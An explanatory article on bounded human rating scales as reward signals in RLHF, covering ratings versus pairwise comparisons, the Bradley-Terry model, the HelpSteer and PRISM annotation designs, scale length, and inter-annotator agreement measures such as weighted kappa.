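# Bounded Human Rating Scales as Reward Signals in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

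## What is a bounded rating scale, and where does it enter the training of a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of the text it generates. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule that identifies good output, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. People judge samples of the model's text, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. Those predictions serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries different actions and shifts towards those that received high scores.

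One way to record the judgment is a bounded rating scale, a set of ordered numbers with a fixed lowest and highest value, on which an annotator (a person who judges generated text for training data) scores one response. Examples include the five stars on a shopping site and a helpfulness score from 0 to 4. The points usually have anchors, which are written descriptions of what each one stands for. Papers in the field often call this a "Likert scale", after the psychologist Rensis Likert. The best-known early RLHF systems learned from annotators' choices of which output was better rather than from such scores.

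### From prompt to trained model

The process starts with a language model that already writes passable text, normally because developers have fine-tuned it on examples written by people, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). This model is the policy, which reinforcement learning will change.

Developers then gather prompts and sample several responses to each. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts as prompts and short summaries as responses. Some summaries came from the current policy, some from its starting version, and some from the people who had written the posts. To build Meta's Llama 2 chat models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, had annotators write the prompts and drew the two responses from different variants of the model so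 that the responses would be more varied.

Next, annotators judge the responses, which can take more than one step. Before comparing two summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' annotators wrote down what they thought each one meant without having seen the original post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post might have missed.

The judgments are used to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a response. A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer, so that it takes a prompt and a finished response and outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next word. It is necessary because reinforcement learning requires far more judgments than people can supply. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, but each of their main reinforcement learning runs went through a million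 episodes, and each episode produced a new summary that had to be scored.

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A KL penalty (a penalty for moving away from the starting model) keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Developers often run several rounds of this process. A reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy's text drifts from the data used to train the reward model, so Touvron and colleagues gathered new judgments on the latest version of the model before each new round of tuning.

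A bounded rating scale enters this process when an annotator records a judgment, and the choice of scale limits the information that later steps can use. If an annotator thinks two responses both deserve a 4 but one is slightly better, they cannot record the difference on a scale that stops at 4.

### Three kinds of judgment

An annotator can score one response by itself, which is called a rating, or judge which of two responses to the same prompt is better, which is called a pairwise comparison. A graded comparison is a pairwise comparison that also records, on a bounded scale, how much better the preferred response is.

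In a hypothetical example that illustrates the differences, a chatbot writes two responses, A and B, to the same question, and three annotators rate the helpfulness of each from 0 to 4.

| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Annotator's own average | Annotator's own standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Annotator 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Annotator 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
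| Mean | 3.67 | 2.00 | | |

The two columns on the right cover everything each annotator has rated in the project, which is also invented. A and B are a small part of what they rated. Annotator 1 tends to give high scores and annotator 2 lower ones. Annotator 3 spreads scores twice as widely as either of the others.

If the same annotators had made pairwise comparisons, the record would hold only three votes for A, and it would look the same whether both answers were superb or both were useless. A graded comparison also records roughly how far apart the answers are, but still not how good either one is. Touvron and colleagues asked annotators to choose a response and then say whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Annotators 1 and 2, who put A one point ahead, might tick "slightly better", and annotator 3, who put it three points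 ahead, might tick "significantly better".

These distinctions are a little less clear in real systems. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators use a nine-point scale, but it ran from confidence that one summary was better to confidence that the other was. This differs from rating how much better a summary is, because a person can be certain that it is only slightly better. The formula for training the reward model used only which summary the annotator preferred. Designs also differ in how they handle ties. The Llama 2 annotators had to choose one response. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which scaled the approach up to modern deep learning, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) let people declare two video clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the pair was dropped from the data.

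### The Bradley-Terry model

A rating is already a number that a model can learn to predict. A comparison is not, so developers who collect comparisons need a rule that connects choices to rewards. Nearly always they use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one response depend on the difference between two rewards:

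$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards that the reward model gives to responses A and B. If $r_A$ is 1.2 and $r_B$ is 0.2, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. With equal rewards it would be 50%, and with a difference of 2 it would be about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' points to estimate who will win.

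At the start of training, the choices are known but the rewards are not, so the training algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. It does this by reducing the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked A in the case above, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator picked B, to which the model had given a probability of only 27%, the loss is 1.31, and the adjustment is larger.

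Only differences between Bradley-Terry rewards affect the model's predictions, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, and the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting the rewards so that summaries written by people averaged 0. The rewards also have no upper or lower limit, and their differences are measured in log-odds. When the same team found that a group of summaries scored 0.5 lower on average, they could interpret this as odds of about 1.6 to 1 against those summaries. The 1.67-point difference between A and B in the table can't be interpreted this way, because the points are steps on a scale defined in advance, and the formula does not apply to them as they stand.

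### Why the early systems used comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking annotators to compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. Annotators took three to five seconds on average to answer, and 900 answers, given in less than an hour, were enough to teach one simulated robot to do backflips. The researchers asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

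They also tested how the choice affected learning. A program that knew the true reward supplied either comparisons or exact totals in place of the annotators. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, and neither format won consistently on the Atari games. The experiment provides little evidence about bounded human ratings. No person scored anything, and the weaker results with totals on the robot tasks were attributed to the totals varying widely in size, which made them hard to predict. Scores between 0 and 4 cannot vary in that way.

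Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the approach to a language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Their annotators picked the best of four texts, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The reward model learned from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with four terms in the denominator instead of two. One footnote explains why they didn't use ratings. In early experiments, people had struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when giving absolute numbers, and on synthetic tasks comparisons had been almost as useful as ratings.

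Stiennon and colleagues also explained their choice of comparisons over ratings only in a footnote, which cites work by Li, Weston and Roller on evaluating dialogue systems. Yet they used ratings to evaluate the results. Annotators scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The largest model trained on human feedback got an overall 7 for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for summaries written by people. Touvron and colleagues gave a different reason for using comparisons. Comparing just two responses per prompt let them collect a more diverse set of prompts, and they left other schemes to future work.

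None of this is a test in which people both rated and compared the same texts. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) criticised "blanket statements" in favour of pairwise comparisons and objected that the OpenAI papers had not evaluated how reliable the signal was. The second objection is a bit harsh, because Ziegler and colleagues reported that they agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%, and Stiennon and colleagues reported 77% agreement between annotators and researchers on a subset of their pairs. But both figures measure agreement on choices, so they don't show how reliably the same people would have used a scale.

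### Where ratings came in instead

Researchers had already tried using ratings to train machine translation systems. Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site could give a machine-translated product title one to five stars, and Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles, in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* The simplest version of their method had no reward model and used the average star rating of the translation shoppers had seen as its reward. Half of the titles had five stars, and the ratings were too unreliable to produce a significant improvement. It was also unclear whether a low rating reflected a shopper's opinion of the translation, the picture beside it or the product.

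Casual ratings from shoppers are a poor test of what careful annotators can do. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) recruited university students who knew German and English, and 16 of them rated 800 translations on a scale from 1, "very bad", to 5, "very good". The researchers used this small set of ratings to train a regression reward model, which predicts the rating itself. Reinforcement learning with this model improved a translation system by more than one point of BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation. A second group of students compared translations in pairs, and agreement between annotators was similar in both groups.

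Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are a prominent example for general-purpose chat models. In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had annotators score each response separately, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness and four other attributes, which are qualities rated one at a time. They did this partly to reduce the amount of work. Rating four responses to a prompt takes four sets of ratings, while comparing every pair takes six comparisons. For ten responses, the numbers are ten and 45.

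Wang and colleagues used these first HelpSteer ratings for SteerLM, an alternative to RLHF that does not use reinforcement learning. They trained a model to predict the attribute scores, labelled a larger collection of conversations with its predictions, and then fine-tuned a language model to write responses that matched given scores. Developers can then control the model's responses by specifying scores, such as a helpfulness of 4 and a toxicity of 0.

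Its successor HelpSteer2 supplied the training data for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model in the ordinary sense. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (October 2024) described two popular ways of training reward models, Bradley-Terry on comparisons and regression on ratings. There was little evidence that either was better, because public datasets did not offer adequately matched ratings and comparisons. For the paper, Nvidia researchers therefore collected comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses, which already had ratings.

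## How is a rating scale for generated text designed?

The designers of a rating scale choose its lowest and highest numbers, which qualities annotators will score, what each point stands for, and whether annotators see one response at a time or several. Most developers publish little about these choices. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) complained about this in *HelpSteer2* and printed their annotation guidelines in an appendix, as they had done for the first HelpSteer dataset. These two Nvidia datasets are therefore good examples to examine in detail.

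### One score or several?

The simplest design is a single score for overall quality. It is cheap to collect, but it doesn't record the reason for the rating, so a reward model has to infer it from what high-scoring responses have in common. Long answers often contain more relevant information and annotators tend to like them, so a model trained only on overall scores can end up rewarding length itself. In the first HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues gave this as a reason for scoring each attribute separately.

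They picked the attributes by looking at what had gone wrong with an earlier dataset. Volunteers in the Open Assistant project had scored responses for quality, creativity and humour, and when Nvidia used those scores for training, some of the resulting answers were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or long-winded. HelpSteer's attributes match these faults almost one for one. They are correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, plus an overall score for helpfulness. Creativity and humour dropped out because they improve a short story but can spoil formal business writing. The Open Assistant scores fit this view. Creativity had a correlation of only 0.34 with quality, and humour had one of −0.10. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.)

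HelpSteer2 kept the same five attributes and added safety, which annotators marked only as a pass or a fail.

Another way to choose attributes is to ask people what they care about. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries before letting them talk to language models. Participants indicated how important various qualities were to them, and the researchers recorded each answer as a number from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Averaging scores across annotators makes more sense for qualities that nearly everyone wants than for one that people weigh so differently.

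Kirk and colleagues also instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so length could not affect the ratings much and nobody had to score it.

### What the points mean in HelpSteer

The anchors in the two sets of Nvidia guidelines are nearly identical. In shortened form, they are:

| Score | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Extremely helpful and fully in the spirit of the prompt | Accurate and complete, with nothing misleading | Clear and self-consistent throughout | Expert: professional vocabulary, as from a lawyer or scientist | Very long or detailed for what the prompt asked |
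| 3 | Mostly helpful, with room for improvement | Mostly accurate, with a little information missing but nothing misleading | One or two confusing places | Advanced: a university student of the subject could have written it | On the long side |
| 2 | Partly helpful, but misses the overall goal in some way | A mix of correct and incorrect information | Some contradictions or confusing passages | Intermediate: people with a high school education can probably follow it | Neither long nor short |
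| 1 | Borderline unhelpful, but usable in a small way | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete | Mostly hard to follow | Simple: may require some elementary or middle school | On the short side, though more could go |
| 0 | Useless; misses the essence of the request | Completely wrong or irrelevant, or the task not attempted | Incomprehensible | Basic: children can understand it | As concise as possible |

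Higher scores are better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while complexity and verbosity scores only describe the response. Expert vocabulary suits a specialist but not a child, and the right amount of detail depends on the question. The verbosity anchors are relative to the prompt, so two responses of the same length can get different scores. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, while "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation is verbose. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a wrong answer can still be succinct, which should help annotators separate verbosity from correctness.

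Worked examples accompany the anchors. In one, the prompt contains a paragraph about a pop song and a yes-or-no question about whether the paragraph includes any religious comments. The answer "No" gets a 4 each for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and a 0 each for complexity and verbosity. The answer "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" is just as correct and coherent, but it gets a 2 for verbosity and only a 3 for helpfulness. In another example, a user asks how to prevent and treat eczema, and the response blames the condition on a tainted body and soul. The response gets a 0 for correctness and fails on safety, but it gets a 3 for coherence because a reader can follow it.

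Descriptive attributes need care when developers combine the five scores into one reward. For reinforcement learning, the HelpSteer2 team used a "goodness" score that left out complexity and verbosity:

$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

With the scores in the guidelines, the answer "No" would have a goodness of 7.6 and the full sentence 6.95. The team also searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. For their 70-billion-parameter reward model, the best weights for helpfulness, correctness and coherence were the same as above, while the best weights for complexity and verbosity were 0.55 and −0.4. These weights would widen the gap between the two answers, giving "No" a goodness of 7.6 and the full sentence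 6.7.

Developers who use the scores to steer a model face the same problem. With the first HelpSteer data, Wang and colleagues asked their SteerLM model for a 4 on all five attributes. The responses in HelpSteer2 were more complex and about three times as long, and asking for a 2 on complexity and verbosity gave better results than asking for a 4.

Written anchors help only if annotators learn them. For the first HelpSteer dataset, annotators took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. The HelpSteer2 guidelines included boxes to tick for specific faults, such as missing key information or repetition. The boxes are useful because a middling correctness score could mean that a response is wrong in places or that it leaves things out.

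### Do the attributes measure different things?

Separate columns on a form don't guarantee separate judgments. The two datasets show the following correlations with helpfulness:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Correctness and helpfulness are nearly the same score in HelpSteer2. Their correlation is 0.943, so correctness alone can account for 89% of the variation in helpfulness (the square of the correlation). In the first HelpSteer dataset, the same calculation gives 72.7%. Wang and colleagues reported that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0%, and presented this as a sign that the four attributes give a comprehensive picture, but the last three added only 0.3 percentage points. Each of their contributions was statistically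 significant, but with 37,120 samples even a tiny contribution can be.

One explanation is that helpfulness really depends on correctness. Wang and colleagues took this view of HelpSteer2, whose responses came from stronger models and averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence. Because nearly all the responses were coherent, factual accuracy mattered more to which ones were helpful. This is plausible, since a wrong answer to a factual question is rarely much use. It also fits the weaker correlation for coherence, because an attribute on which most responses score similarly can't explain much of the variation in helpfulness.

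The other explanation is the halo effect, in which a person's general impression of something influences their judgment of its particular qualities. The same annotator scored all five attributes of a response. An annotator who liked a response could have given it a high score for correctness without checking the facts, and might have had little else to rely on when the facts were hard to check. The guidelines allowed for such cases with a box for annotators who were unsure of their correctness score. The correlation of 0.943 is also higher than the final agreement between annotators on helpfulness itself, which was 0.79 on a related measure. This is only weak evidence of a halo effect, because averaging several annotators' scores before calculating a correlation would raise it.

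The low correlation for verbosity is only weak evidence against a halo effect, because a favourable impression would pull scores towards the good end of a scale, and verbosity has no good end. A correlation of 0.06 also doesn't show that length is irrelevant to helpfulness. If annotators liked medium-length answers and disliked both curt and rambling ones, verbosity would matter a lot, yet its correlation with helpfulness could still be zero. Wang and colleagues interpreted the drop from 0.26 to 0.06 as a sign that length was influencing annotators less. However, the average response had grown from 497 to 1,493 characters, so further detail may have had less to add.

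The wording of the anchors probably also contributes to the correlation between correctness and helpfulness. Correctness covers completeness and whether the response did the task, so it overlaps with helpfulness by definition. In an example from the first guidelines, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and one response just copies the passage's first sentence. The response contains no error, but it gets a 1 for correctness and a 0 for helpfulness. Careful annotators who followed these instructions would produce a high correlation even without a halo effect.

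Even the rise in correlation from 0.85 to 0.94 is hard to interpret. The first dataset had one annotator per response and HelpSteer2 had at least three, which reduces noise if their scores are averaged. Helpfulness scores also varied more in HelpSteer2, with a standard deviation of 1.27 compared with 0.98, and a wider spread tends to raise correlations.

A better test would compare different people's scores for the same response. If one annotator's correctness score predicted another annotator's helpfulness score almost as well as it predicted the first annotator's own, the halo effect must be small. If it predicted the other annotator's score less well, by more than ordinary disagreement could explain, that would suggest a halo effect.

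Some evidence suggests that the overlapping scores were still worth collecting. Wang and colleagues retrained their SteerLM model several times, leaving out one attribute each time, and tested it on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. The full model scored 7.54. It scored 6.92 without correctness and 7.17 without helpfulness, so neither attribute fully replaced the other. Leaving out helpfulness also slightly raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, from 0.561 to 0.575. The scores without coherence, complexity or verbosity were between 7.07 and 7.13, too close on an 80-question test to tell which of the three matters most.

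### How many points?

A scale with few points produces many ties. HelpSteer2 converted its training data into pairs, treating the response with the higher helpfulness score as the better one and discarding pairs with equal scores. This left 7,221 of roughly 10,150 pairs, so nearly three in ten were ties. Some of the tied responses must have been about equally good, but others probably differed by less than the scale could record.

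Adding points to a scale lets people express smaller differences, but only if they can judge those differences consistently. Psychologists have studied this for about a century, mostly with questionnaires. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester, to think of a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated five aspects of its service, such as promptness, on eleven different scales. Ten of these had between 2 and 11 points, with labels only at the ends ("very poor" and "very good"). For the eleventh, respondents wrote a number from 0 to 100. Each person saw the scales in a different random order, and 129 people filled in the questionnaire again one to three weeks later.

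The table gives some of the results. Test–retest reliability is the correlation between a person's answers on the two occasions. Validity is the correlation between the five ratings combined and a separate overall rating of the shop or restaurant. The last two columns give respondents' opinions of each scale, scored from 0 to 100.

| Points | Test–retest reliability | Validity | Easy to use | Let me express my feelings |
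|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 78.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 81.4 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 82.0 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82.3 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 81.0 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83.2 | 76.0 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 74.1 | 79.3 |

Preston and Colman recommended 7, 9 or 10 points and said that the popularity of five-point scales "seems to be less justified". They make a good case against very short scales but a weak one against five points. The five-point scale's reliability did not differ significantly from any other scale's, and none of the differences in validity were significant. They also measured how well each rating matched a person's combined ratings of the same aspect of service on all the scales. On this measure, five points did significantly better than two, three or four, and none of the longer scales did significantly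 better than five. The clearest disadvantage of five points was that people felt less able to express themselves.

The study also differs from the rating of generated text. It measured whether people were consistent with themselves, while a reward model usually learns from many annotators whose scores have to mean roughly the same thing. Preston and Colman cited a 1985 computer simulation by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, in which agreement between raters improved as the scale grew to seven points and then barely changed, even at 100 points. Respondents also rated a shop or restaurant they already knew, whereas an annotator has to read a new response each time, and careless reading could easily matter more than the difference between five points and seven.

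Most recent experiments on rating generated text use language models as raters, but *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also involved people. Twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items on three scales, one scale at a time and in random order. Agreement between people and language models was highest on the scale from 0 to 5. This is weak evidence about how many points a scale should have, because the students could use fractions, which gave the 0-to-5 scale far more than six possible scores. Agreement with a language model is also a different goal from agreement among people. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), a model that judged creativity did best with five points, but the rank correlation was only 0.22, compared with roughly zero for three or seven points.

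### Labels, midpoints and negative numbers

The Nvidia scales have a written description for every point, while Preston and Colman labelled only the ends. According to *Should I label all scale points or just the end points*, an article in *Survey Practice*, full labels can make answers more reliable and valid, especially among people with less education. They can also keep irrelevant features of the form from affecting answers. In one set of web surveys, the colour of the scale's shading affected people's answers, and full labels removed this effect.

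Labeling every point limits how many points a scale can have. A designer can write five distinct descriptions of helpfulness, perhaps seven, but not a hundred that annotators could tell apart. Preston and Colman used bare numbers for the middle points of their scales, so their results can't show whether a longer scale would work better than a five-point scale with every point labeled.

A scale with an odd number of points has a midpoint, which suits undecided raters but is also an easy choice for lazy ones. An even number forces raters to lean one way. Preston and Colman tested both kinds, and their results show no sign of reliability rising and falling between odd and even scales. Reliability was 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 for five, six and seven points, and 0.94 for both eight and nine.

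When the points on a scale have anchors, the midpoint doesn't have to be neutral. On the HelpSteer verbosity scale, a 2 means the response is an ordinary length. On the helpfulness scale, a 2 means it missed the user's overall goal in some way. Annotators who use 2 to mean "average" or "not sure" would therefore misreport helpfulness but not verbosity. HelpSteer2 included a confidence box that let annotators record doubts about correctness separately. Kirk and colleagues let participants mark individual qualities of a response as not applicable.

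The numbers on a scale can also affect people's answers. Survey respondents tend to interpret a negative number as the opposite of a quality, and a low positive number as its absence. A scale from 0 to 4 therefore suits helpfulness, which a response can lack. Verbosity runs between two opposites, so a scale from −2 to 2 might suit it better. Language models are also sensitive to these changes. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing whether the scale included negative numbers moved 16% of texts into a different category on scales with separate points, and 24% on continuous scales.

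### Sliders

A slider avoids the question of how many points to offer. After the survey, the PRISM participants held live conversations with 21 language models. They rated each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues hid the score from participants so that they would not anchor on particular numbers or try to match scores from earlier conversations.

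The researchers chose the slider because it encouraged people to answer subjectively and recorded how strongly they preferred one response to another. It also let the researchers compare scores with rankings, since scores can be converted into a ranking but not the reverse.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that using the slider takes more thought than choosing a favourite, which adds noise, and that one person's scores are harder to compare with another's. Comparison is harder still because the scale has only two labels and participants received no guidelines on what counts as a good response. The PRISM researchers chose this design deliberately because they wanted to record how people from different backgrounds disagreed about values and controversial subjects, and guidelines would have hidden some of that disagreement. Nvidia wanted its annotators to agree, so detailed anchors made sense.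 The PRISM ratings are well suited to research on individual preferences, and *PRISM-X* (2026) used them to study how to fine-tune models for particular people.

A score from 1 to 100 also looks more precise than it is. A person who puts the slider at 74 today might put it at 69 tomorrow without having changed their mind. Preston and Colman tested a scale from 0 to 100, though not a slider, and found that its test–retest reliability was significantly lower than that of scales with eight or nine points.

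Continuous scores avoid the coarse rounding of a very short scale. When the language models in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* switched between continuous scores and separate points, their scores moved by an average of 15% of the scale's length with three points and 8% with 21. About a fifth of the texts changed category in both cases, so the format still mattered on the longer scale.

### One response at a time or several together?

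HelpSteer2 annotators rated two responses to the same prompt one after the other, whereas the first HelpSteer annotators rated each response separately. An initial analysis by Wang and colleagues suggested that rating in sequence produced better-calibrated scores, because annotators who had just read both responses were more likely to score one much higher when it was much better. It also discouraged careless work and made the scores easier to check. The team cut the number of responses per prompt from four to two to reduce annotators' mental effort. They also made several other improvements, including using more annotators per response, so it is unclear how much rating in sequence helped by itself.

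In PRISM, participants saw up to four responses to their opening prompt, each from a different model, and the model with the highest score continued the conversation. This gave them a practical reason to rank the responses correctly, but less reason to care about the exact scores. In later turns, they compared two responses from the chosen model. These responses were more alike in style and content, and their scores were closer together.

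Showing responses together gives ratings some of the advantages of pairwise comparison, but it also makes each rating depend on the other responses shown. A response that deserves a 3 according to the anchors might get a 2 beside a brilliant answer and a 4 beside a terrible one. A reward model trained on these ratings without the neighbouring responses would treat the same response as having two different levels of quality. Detailed anchors should reduce this problem by giving annotators a fixed standard. When a slider has labels only at its ends, the most obvious standard is the neighbouring responses.

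## How reliable are the ratings, and can they be corrected?

Besides quality and neighbouring responses, the annotator can also affect a rating. Some annotators are stricter than others, and the same person can score the same response differently on two days. Researchers measure these problems separately, as inter-annotator agreement (how closely different people's scores for the same response match) and intra-annotator consistency (how closely one person's scores match when they rate the same response again).

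Annotators can rate consistently and still disagree with each other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same scores every time, so asking them to rate the same responses again would not reveal the disagreement.

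In the translation study with university students, Kreutzer and colleagues repeated 200 of the 800 translations to measure how well the students agreed with themselves and with one another. On Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, the students averaged 0.40 with themselves and only 0.23 with one another. Someone whose scores vary too much at random to match their own repeat scores can't be expected to match anyone else's better. Roughly speaking, most of the disagreement came from the students' own inconsistency, and a smaller part came from differences between them.

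Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in the PRISM slider ratings. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person rated, 136 pairs (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 cases the exchanges were identical, and the researchers attributed 25 of these to "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no real opinion.

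That is plausible for a greeting, but the responses shown beside it may also have affected its score. The same greeting could have scored 100 if it was the best of the four and 10 if it was the worst.

### Measuring agreement

Counting how often two annotators give the same score is misleading, because two people who give nearly everything a 4 will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The quadratic-weighted version also treats large differences as much worse than small ones, which suits an ordered scale:

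$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of responses that got score $i$ from one annotator and $j$ from the other. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if each annotator kept their own mix of scores but assigned them independently. The number of points on the scale is $k$. On a scale from 0 to 4, a difference of four points has a weight of 1 and a difference of one point has 1/16.

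Suppose two annotators rate five responses:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second annotator | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The divisor in the weights cancels out, so kappa can be calculated from squared differences alone. The observed differences are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, and their squares average 0.6. The chance level is the average squared difference when each of the first annotator's scores is paired with every one of the second's. Over these 25 pairings it is 3.32, so kappa is 1 − 0.6/3.32, or 0.82. Unweighted kappa, which counts every mismatch as complete disagreement, would be 0.29 for the same scores. A kappa for a rating scale is therefore hard to interpret unless its weights are reported too.

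Krippendorff's alpha is also one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, but it calculates the chance level from everyone's pooled scores. Researchers use it when there are more than two annotators or when each has rated only some of the responses. It has different versions for ordered categories and for scores with meaningful distances between them. On the five responses above, the version based on squared differences gives 0.84, close to the weighted kappa.

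Wang and colleagues preferred weighted kappa to alpha for HelpSteer2 because they had about 1,000 annotators, and the same people rarely rated the same set of responses. This is an odd reason to avoid alpha, which can be calculated even when each annotator rates only some of the responses.

### How HelpSteer2 reached high agreement

The team reported kappa at three stages:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
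|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Three annotators rated each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it, and the team kept the three annotations that agreed most. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about one in five needed the extra two.

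Nvidia and its contractor, Scale AI, also clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. At least two people reviewed each annotation. Scale AI removed the work of annotators it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others.

In the final step, the team dropped a prompt if the helpfulness scores for either of its responses still differed by more than two points. This removed about 10% of the samples. Filtering across all stages removed about half of the annotations. The final step used only helpfulness scores, which explains why agreement rose by about 0.08 for both helpfulness and the closely related correctness rating, but by only 0.01 for complexity.

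Wang and colleagues took these steps because their early experiments suggested that noisy scores make it harder for a reward model to learn which responses deserve high scores. Their results are consistent with this. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on the first HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per response. But the two datasets also had different prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

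### Two ways to misread kappa

Selecting the scores that agree raises agreement even if the scores are random. If five people rate each response by picking a number from 0 to 4 at random, kappa between any two of them is zero on average. Keeping only the three closest scores for each response raises kappa among the remaining scores to about 0.8. The two-point rule, which drops every response whose scores differ by more than two points, raises kappa to 0.5 when each response has three random scores.

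HelpSteer2's annotators were clearly not guessing. Random scores would differ by more than two points on 48% of responses, but only one in five responses needed extra annotators. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was also 0.465 in the initial collection. The final kappa of 0.791 covers only the scores kept after selection, so it doesn't measure how well a new annotator would agree with them. Nobody can tell from the three stages how much of the rise came from clearer guidelines and how much from discarding disagreement.

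Kappa can also be low when annotators almost always agree. Suppose two people rate ten responses and each gives nine 4s and one 3, but they give the 3 to different responses. They agree on eight of the ten and never differ by more than one point. The average squared difference is 0.2, while chance would give 0.18, so kappa is −0.11. When nearly all the scores are the same, chance agreement is so high that a couple of small mismatches can bring kappa down to zero or below.

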